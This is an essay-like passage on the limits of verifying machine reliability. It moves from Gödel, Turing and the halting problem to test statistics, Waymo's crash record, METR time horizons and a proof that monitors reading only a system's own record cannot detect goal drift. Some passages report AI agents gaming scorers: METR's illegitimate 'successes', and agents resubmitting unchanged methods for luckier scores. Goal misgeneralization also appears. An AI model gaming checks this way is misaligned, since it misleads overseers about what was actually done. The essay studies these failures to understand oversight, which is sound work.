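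The halting problem shows why any formal system that proves only true statements must leave some truths unproved. Suppose such a system could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. We could then solve the halting problem by running a program to see whether it stops while searching through all possible proofs for one that it never will. Either the run or the search would eventually succeed. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, there must be a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever.

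For a system F, Gödel's proof constructs a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. F can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

Lucas presented his argument against machine minds in 1959, and Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994.

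1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly what a certain mathematician can prove.
2. What the machine can prove is the set of theorems of some formal system F.
3. The machine therefore cannot prove F's Gödel sentence, G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the machine does not match the mathematician after all.

The standard objection to step 4 is that the mathematician would first have to know that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, she can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Machines have also checked Gödel's theorems. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, lists a study by Andrea Vestrucci of versions in four proof checkers.

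The mathematician may have good grounds to believe that a simple system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but someone could add that belief to the machine as an axiom. In Lucas's argument, F has to capture all of her mathematical reasoning, including her mistakes, and nobody could examine such a system and see that it is consistent. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege had spent years building a logical system as a foundation for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that the system was inconsistent.

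Lucas answered that people correct contradictions when they discover them, so their mistakes do not make them inconsistent in the relevant sense. But people can correct the contradictions they find without knowing that none remain, and a machine can also withdraw a statement.

Penrose's later version relies more on the mathematician's trust in her own reasoning. If she found out that she was equivalent to F, she would trust F too, and could then conclude that G was true. This is a better argument, but it shows only that she can't know both that she is equivalent to F and that F is sound. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had pointed out in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to know which one. So the argument leaves open whether human mathematicians surpass every machine.

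### Adding what is missing

Turing explored another response to Gödel in 1939. If a system L₀ cannot prove its own consistency, we can add the statement that L₀ is consistent as an axiom and get a stronger system, L₁. L₁ cannot prove its own consistency either, so we add another axiom to get L₂, and so on. After infinitely many stages, we can combine all these systems into one, L_ω, add the statement that L_ω is consistent, and continue. Turing called these sequences ordinal logics, after the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the infinite.

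As Li and colleagues summarise, the method can prove every true statement that some checkable property holds for all natural numbers, given the right choice of stages. Solomon Feferman later showed that adding a stronger principle at each stage makes every true statement of arithmetic provable.

A machine cannot escape Gödel's theorems by following this procedure unaided. It can add the next axiom mechanically, but to go past infinitely many stages it needs a finite description of them, such as a program that lists them one after another. This description, which logicians call a notation, is valid only if the program keeps producing proper stages forever. No algorithm can always tell whether it will, for much the same reason that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

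To prove that every number has some property, Turing used a notation whose program tests the numbers one at a time and lists the usual stages as long as every number passes. If a number failed, the program would refer to a stage that does not come earlier, making the notation invalid. The notation is therefore valid only if every number has the property. Anyone who knows that it is valid has, in effect, already settled the question, so the method moves the difficulty from the proof to the choice of notation.

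Turing called the ability to recognise a valid notation "intuition" and the ability to work within the rules "ingenuity". Li and colleagues see the same division in AI oversight, where a monitor that follows rules sometimes needs information or a decision from elsewhere. The analogy is helpful, but Turing's result does not show that human intuition always chooses correctly. Someone who accepts an invalid notation may end up with false axioms.

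A mild form of the same problem affects proof checkers. Two checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That proof assumes set theory, and proving that set theory is consistent would require assumptions that go beyond it. Mathematicians have to accept some axioms without proof, whether or not a machine does the checking.

### Hard problems and undecidable classes

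An undecidable class of questions is different from a single question that nobody has answered yet. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, remained unproven for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and ran it through several independent checkers, including con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and confirmed a shorter version of about 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,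 2026). People will take longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft explanation from November 22 is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 of its steps without proof.

The proof is strong evidence that machines can help solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not. It has no bearing on undecidability, because a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in the sense that the halting problem is. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them answers the question correctly, even if nobody knows which. Such a trivial algorithm had always existed for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had a proof.

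Logicians also call a statement undecidable in a formal system if that system can neither prove nor refute it. Before November, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was undecidable in this sense in Lean's system, and now we know that it is not. Other statements are undecidable in it, by Gödel's theorem, provided that the system is consistent.

The hypothesis can even be restated as a question about halting. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is true if and only if, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum of the divisors of *n* is at most

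Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32. A program could try one number after another and stop as soon as a number's divisors added up to more than its limit. Until November 2026, nobody could prove that this program would run forever. If Li and colleagues' system had been simulating the program, nobody could have proved that the system would keep its goal either.

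The halting problem remains unsolvable even if an algorithm found this proof, because Turing's argument applies to that algorithm too. The argument produces a program that the algorithm either misjudges or never finishes analysing. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a housing office would ever need to run that program.

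## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

A proof can cover every possible input, but most of what the housing office wants from its program has no specification precise enough for a proof. Nobody has formally defined a clear letter or a suspicious payslip. For tasks like these, the office has to test the program and count its mistakes, and even a test that finds no mistakes supports a weaker claim of reliability than people tend to expect.

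### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a program fails on each case with probability *f*, and a failure on one case makes failure on another neither more nor less likely. It then gets *n* cases in a row right with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If that probability is very low, a faultless run is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *f*. Statisticians often set the threshold at 5 percent:

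(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and, for small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is nearly −*f*. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the office needs 2,995 faultless cases, and the rule gives 3,000. For a rate below 1 in 1,000,000, it needs about 2,995,700, and the rule gives 3 million.

An office that can accept one faulty letter in ten thousand therefore has to check 30,000 letters and find no faults. If it finds one faulty letter, it needs about 47,000 in total, and if it finds two, about 63,000.

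The 95 percent means that a program with a failure rate of exactly *f* would pass the test only one time in 20, and a worse one less often. It is not the probability that the program is good enough, which also depends on what the office knew before the test. Suppose the program is either good, with one failure in 10,000 cases, or poor, with one in 500, and it gets its first thousand cases right. A good program does this 90 percent of the time and a poor one 14 percent. If the office thought beforehand that the two were equally likely, it should now be 87 percent sure that the program is good. If it thought there was a 10 percent chance that the program was good, it should now be only 43 percent sure.

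### Test miles for driverless cars

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

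That distance is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their fatality rate to within 20 percent. The relative uncertainty of a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x*, which falls to 0.2 when *x* is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur in about 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

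Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare them. Google's test fleet had not driven even that far by 2015, with only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could show by test-driving alone, before releasing its cars, that they would kill no more people than human drivers do. The US fatality rate, the benchmark for that comparison, has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

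Even a car that never crashed would have to drive the full 275 million miles, because the rule already assumes a perfect record. By the same rule, confirming the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such an error.

The calculation considers only a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have. The objection is fair but only helps to a limited extent, because the post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

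### What the driverless record can settle

The taxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. They were covering more than 4 million miles a week earlier in the year, so they must have passed 275 million in July. That meets Kalra and Paddock's standard only if no one died. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

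Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so at most about three could have been fatal. At the national rate for human drivers, the same distance would also produce only about three deaths. If any of Waymo's crashes was fatal, the record is too short to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

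The evidence is strong for less severe outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, and 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment against 1.61, both 82 percent lower. Waymo's researchers had earlier published comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) says the first covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes, while the second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that suspected serious injuries were 85 percent lower in the second study.

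Researchers outside Waymo found a smaller but still large difference. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. To correct for this, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. It judged that 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads, from all companies, met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

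Empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and an empty car has nobody in it to injure. But airbags in Waymo's cars fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

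Several other questions remain open. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and none of its cities gets much snow. Its cars had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 expected from the benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other driverless car companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

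### When past trials stop counting

The 3/*f* rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the tests are a fair sample of actual use. In a reply on the same mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Thomas (2016) points out that test miles count only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and as often.

A failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how common they are. Suppose the housing program misreads one printed page in 100,000 and one handwritten page in 50. If 1 percent of pages are handwritten, its overall failure rate is

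0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00021,

or about one in 4,800. Then the city opens a counter for people without a computer, and the share of handwritten pages rises to 20 percent. The failure rate is now about one in 250. The program is exactly the same, and its earlier results were correct, but they no longer describe its work.

Trials may also fail together. If the program writes 3,000 letters from one template and the template cites the wrong deadline, all 3,000 are wrong. If the deadline is right, the office still has evidence about only one template, because the letters are not independent.

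Software updates make it hard to collect enough evidence on any one version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need well over a year without an update to collect 275 million miles on one version, and it would presumably find something to fix before then.

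Resetting the count to zero after every update would be too strict, since a new parking routine probably has little effect on left turns. But the count alone cannot show how much of the old record still applies. Insurers handle a similar problem by averaging a city's own claims record with the pooled records of other places, giving the city's record more weight as it grows. Jang applied such a model to four cities where Waymo's cars had driven a total of about 116 million miles. Each city's own record got a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of every estimate came from the pooled record.

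Waymo pools data from different software versions when it compares crash rates, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. It approves a release based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests and other evidence, that the car is safe enough. It uses the crash record only as a check afterwards.

### The same scores from different rules

Even a large test can fail to distinguish a good program from a bad one. Li and colleagues cite experiments on underspecification in which models performed about equally well on validation data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is held back from training. The same models behaved differently in stress tests that imitated actual use.

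Suppose that in the housing office's old files, every flat in the harbour district is damp and no other flat is. One model learns to recognise damp, and another learns to recognise the district. Both get every old file right. Another 30,000 files from the same archive would not show which model recognises damp, but a single damp flat outside the district would. The office can use the 3/*f* rule to work out how many cases it needs, but not whether they are the right ones.

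In related experiments on goal misgeneralization, trained agents kept their skills in a changed environment but used them to pursue the wrong objective, something that had only accompanied the reward during training. In the best-known example, an agent was trained on a game where the coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the agent still looks competent.

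Those agents were small networks trained on simple games. The frontier models that now infer the goals of unfamiliar games have learned far more, and a model that has learned what coins are for would probably not make that mistake. But if two goals always coincide in the training data, the data cannot show which one the designers meant, however capable the model is. Designers can separate the goals by moving the coin in some training levels, but only if they notice the coincidence.

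Learned skills can also carry over well to new places. Waymo began service in Austin in 2024, and in a small sample through that year, IIHS found that its cars crashed at a rate 4 percent higher than human drivers there. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which now cover 21 million miles, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The two comparisons use different outcomes, but the later one gives no sign that the cars drive badly in a city they entered late.

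### Limiting the conditions of use

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For a car, these might be certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning they drive without human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars would do so under all conditions, but IIHS notes that none exist yet.

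A restricted domain gives testers something definite to sample. Nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of "driving anywhere", but a company can sample trips on the mapped streets of Phoenix by driving there. If it drives enough ordinary trips, situations that nobody could fully list in advance, such as a mattress in the road or a street parade, will turn up about as often as they do in normal use, and the crash rate will include the car's mistakes with them. This does not work for very rare situations, since an event that happens on one trip in ten million will probably not occur in a million trips.

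Tests within a limited domain support no claim about reliability outside it. As Quartz (2026) reports, analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, so a person still has to drive on a farm track. Each extension, for example to freeways or to a snowy city, needs new evidence.

A car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain, for example when snow starts in the middle of a trip, and then do something safe, since it cannot simply switch off. Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the crash record reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together.

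The housing office could limit its program to printed forms from applicants with a fixed address, test it on a fair sample of those forms, and send all other forms to a clerk. But people who write by hand or live on a boat would wait longer, and some of them may be in greater need than the other applicants.

### Do people meet the standard?

No individual driver could pass Kalra and Paddock's test of 275 million miles without a fatal accident. Someone who drives 14,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 840,000 miles, so the test would take more than 320 lifetimes of driving. Countries nevertheless license people after a short driving test.

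One reason to treat new drivers and new machines differently is that people have already driven trillions of miles, so an insurer can use their record to estimate a new driver's risk before that person has driven at all. A new kind of machine has no comparable record, though a new version of a familiar machine partly does. The average for human drivers is still a poor guide to any particular person, who may be much more dangerous than most.

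The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is not especially demanding. Waymo says a comparison with sober drivers would be useful, but nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers travel. Waymo can be compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Jang reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models and 92 percent fewer than drivers in general.

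The clerks in the housing office would fail a strict test too, because a clerk who writes 2,000 letters a year would need 15 faultless years to support an error rate below one in 10,000. The office can learn more, and sooner, by giving similar cases to the clerks and the program and comparing their errors. If the clerks make mistakes in 5 percent of cases and the program in 1 percent, 300 cases each will usually be enough to show the difference, but not to show which is more likely to make the rare mistake that leaves a family without a home.

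## Reliability on clear tasks and on tasks of judgement

The housing office can compare error rates only for tasks where somebody can say what an error is. If the arguments about goals and standards are right, machines should do well on such tasks, and worse where part of the work is deciding what counts as success. Researchers have tested AI systems on both kinds of work, and the results broadly fit this pattern. But the reason may instead be that engineers find it easier to improve a machine when they can score what it does.

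### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon is not how long the agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

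For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

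Agents succeed more often on shorter tasks, so the 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon, and a user who wants fewer failures has to hand over smaller pieces of work. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Li and colleagues cite horizons of about 55 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent, from METR's corrected measurements of March 2026. These figures give a *k* of about 1.37.

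The horizons have since grown much longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 estimated the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 percent success, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and 1.5 hours for 80 percent success. METR thought that companies' internal models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 percent, but its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

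An office that can accept one faulty letter in ten thousand needs far more than 80 percent reliability. Taken literally, the curve gives a 99 percent horizon of just under two minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 44 seconds for the much stronger models of 2026. The stronger models are unlikely to be less dependable on very short tasks, so the curve is probably a poor guide for such tasks. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

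In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

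The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10 percent. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon, like an accuracy figure, does not show which tasks a system fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

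### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether an agent has succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be so hard to read that a colleague would send it back.

Agents can take shortcuts even when the criteria are clear. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate. In those cases, the agents had satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the intended task.

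EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers' work. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. METR's figures from May would predict higher rates, about 72 percent on a three-hour task and 61 percent on a six-hour one, even though they describe older models.

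Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam's comparison implies an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Some of this gap comes from how people measure performance. METR's contractors knew nothing about a project when they started, so a task that took them three hours might take an experienced employee one. Some tasks that researchers assign may be impossible for anyone. OpenAI's measure counts only work that agents finish without human help, but people sometimes step in even when an agent has not failed, such as when a researcher sees the first results and decides that she wants a different experiment.

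These effects probably do not explain the whole gap, but the gap does not simply separate clear tasks from tasks of judgement. OpenAI estimated success at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Engineers can test whether serving code works, whereas someone who monitors a training run has to notice that something looks odd. If judgement were the main obstacle, one would expect serving code to have the higher estimate.

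METR's time horizon does not measure how well an agent performs when a person's goals form during the work. METR (2026) notes that its suite has no tasks involving repeated interaction with a person. An agent with a horizon of several years could be either poor or excellent at helping a councillor work out what she wants from a housing rule.

### Faster progress on clear tasks

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A METR team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

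The speed-up is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

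Whatever the exact figure, a list of well-specified tasks that machines cannot do is likely to go out of date quickly. The estimate is much less informative about judgement, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Rapid progress under that arrangement does not show whether the agents could take over those decisions.

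In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some hard software tasks that none of the public models METR had tested had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model showed poor judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work, including designing new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

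Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems somewhat at odds with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent without being one that METR would run.

### Finding a method and judging a proposal

Two studies of AI safety research from August 2026 show the contrast more sharply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

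An agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. On each benchmark, a method's result was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so they could not succeed by neglecting one. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen.

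For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The contest was not quite fair. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods and so partly due to luck. They do show that agents can find good methods when people have supplied a good way to score them.

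The agents also had to choose what to try. In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from, but they did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So the agents apparently did not need human taste in research ideas, at least on problems where an experiment quickly shows whether an idea works.

People still had to define what counted as cheating. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Because this could work, the researchers needed a separate rule against it.

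*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals without trying them. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that a human expert would agree with the researchers' preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

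The best model judged 55 of the 92 pairs correctly, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 55 right about 4 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five people tossing coins would do so is about 18 percent. The result is weak evidence that the best model judges proposals better than chance. It is much stronger evidence that the model judges them less well than the experts, because a judge who was right 77 percent of the time would very rarely get as few as 55 right.

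Expert preferences are also a debatable standard. The experts would disagree with nearly a quarter of the labels, even after discussion and with the less confident judgements removed. Baig and colleagues measure whether a model can identify the proposal that researchers prefer, which may turn out to be useless. A model with better foresight than the experts would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

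More pairs would reduce the margin of error but would not solve this problem. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 machine-learning proposals for a benchmark called SoundnessBench, but its labels also come from reviewers' opinions. Carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results would be expensive, and people would still have to decide whether a modest but certain finding is worth more than a bold failure that others learn from.

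The two August studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between their results does not measure how much judgement matters. But they suggest that the agents lacked the ability to pick the best idea without testing it. Chen and colleagues' agents did not need this ability, because they could try 150 ideas and keep the best one. In TASTE, a model gets only the text of the proposals. The housing office is often in the same position as that model, because it cannot house the same families under two different rules and see which works better.

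### Solving problems and understanding them

Mathematics has the clearest standard of success for machines, since a computer can check a formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

That is a success rate of about 9 percent, which would be far too low for a program that writes letters. It matters much less in mathematics because nobody has to use a failed attempt. If a checker rejects every wrong proof, the proofs that pass are dependable however many attempts failed. Not every manuscript was checked this way, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

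A whole process can thus be far more reliable than the machine inside it, provided that checking is accurate and takes little effort. The office could use the same approach to ensure that no flat goes to two households, but not to ensure that the allocation is fair, since nobody has written a program that recognises a fair allocation.

In September 2026, before these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

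The medalists regard a proof as a step towards understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of understanding because people rarely did one without the other. Machines have weakened that connection. For example, a computer could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis well before people understood it. A step can therefore become more reliable while people get less of what they wanted from the activity.

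The declaration does not show that machines cannot help people understand mathematics. A model that can find a proof may also be able to explain it, simplify it or point out which idea made it work. If the goal is human understanding, people have to do the understanding because of that goal, not because of any weakness in the machine. Some users of mathematics, such as an engineer who relies on a theorem, may only need to know that a result is true.

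OpenAI's results also leave open whether a model that solves 372 problems could choose good ones, because people supplied the list. Many famous problems are famous because generations of mathematicians judged that working on them would be fruitful, and nobody can check that kind of judgement quickly.

### Why judgement lags

Training explains much of the gap in reliability between clear tasks and tasks of judgement. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Engineers find it harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. It may take years, for example, to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile.

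This is a practical limit, which people could reduce by training models on expert judgements, collecting records of how past projects turned out, or breaking a vague question into parts that they can test. Test design improved within a year, which suggests that such judgement can improve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so people may not be able to tell how quickly this gap is closing.

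Most of the judgements in these studies are still steps toward a given goal. METR could call Claude Mythos 5's choice of measures poor only because the research task had a purpose that better measures would have served. A more capable model could choose well, and no argument about who sets goals rules that out.

The tests cannot show that machines are unable in principle to set goals, because scoring requires an accepted standard. If the council has not decided what public housing is for, there is no correct answer against which to score a program or a councillor.

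## What a system's own record cannot show

A council that has settled on a standard still has to find out whether its program meets it. Li and colleagues show that sometimes no person or program, however capable, can tell from the program's logs, because the logs would be the same whether or not the program had met the standard.

### Drift and anchors

Their model divides a system's work into decision units, each of which is either correct or incorrect once the system has finished any checking and correction. For a coding agent, a unit might be one cycle of editing a file, running the tests and trying again. For the housing program, it might be one application.

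The internal record is everything the system can read about its own run: inputs, states, outputs and logs. It also includes the system's code or instructions if the system can read them.

A system drifts when the goal it is pursuing differs from the one set by the people in charge. Whether it has drifted depends on the world as well as the system's record. Suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. If the alias leads to service B instead, the agent will update B, though its instructions, its commands and the replies it receives may be exactly the same as if it had updated A. Li and colleagues count this as drift, though in ordinary language we would probably say that the agent had the right goal but updated the wrong service.

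An anchor is a point where information or a judgement from outside the record enters the run. For this agent, it could be an authenticated identifier showing which service the alias points to.

### Two runs with the same record

A language model may write a report whose bibliography lists an article with its authors, title, journal and year. The text of the report is the same whether the article exists or the model made it up.

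Li and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that if two possible runs leave the same internal record but only one of them has drifted, no checker that reads only the record is right about both.

1. Call the shared record R. The checker reads nothing else, so its verdict depends only on R.
2. It therefore gives both runs the same verdict.
3. The correct verdicts are different, because one run has drifted and the other has not.
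4. So the checker is wrong about at least one of them.

Every work the report cites must exist. A reference to a fabricated article can look exactly like a reference to a genuine one, so a checker that reads only the report must either accept both, and miss the fabrication, or reject both, and reject a genuine article. A hundred checkers reading the same report would do no better. Choosing at random would not help either, because the checker would be just as likely to accept the fabricated reference as the genuine one.

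The proof is much simpler than Turing's and does not assume that the checker is a computer. It describes the same kind of limit as the income form, which did not show how two earners split their total. It is harder to show that a particular system can produce two such runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a goal set from outside is not enough to establish this. For example, if the housing program sorts applicants by points, its record contains both the points and the order, so a checker can confirm the sorting without outside information.

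An outside reference is enough to judge a run if all possible runs with the same record and reference should get the same verdict. For example, a library catalogue can show whether an article exists, but usually not whether it supports the claim it is cited for, because checking that requires the article's text.

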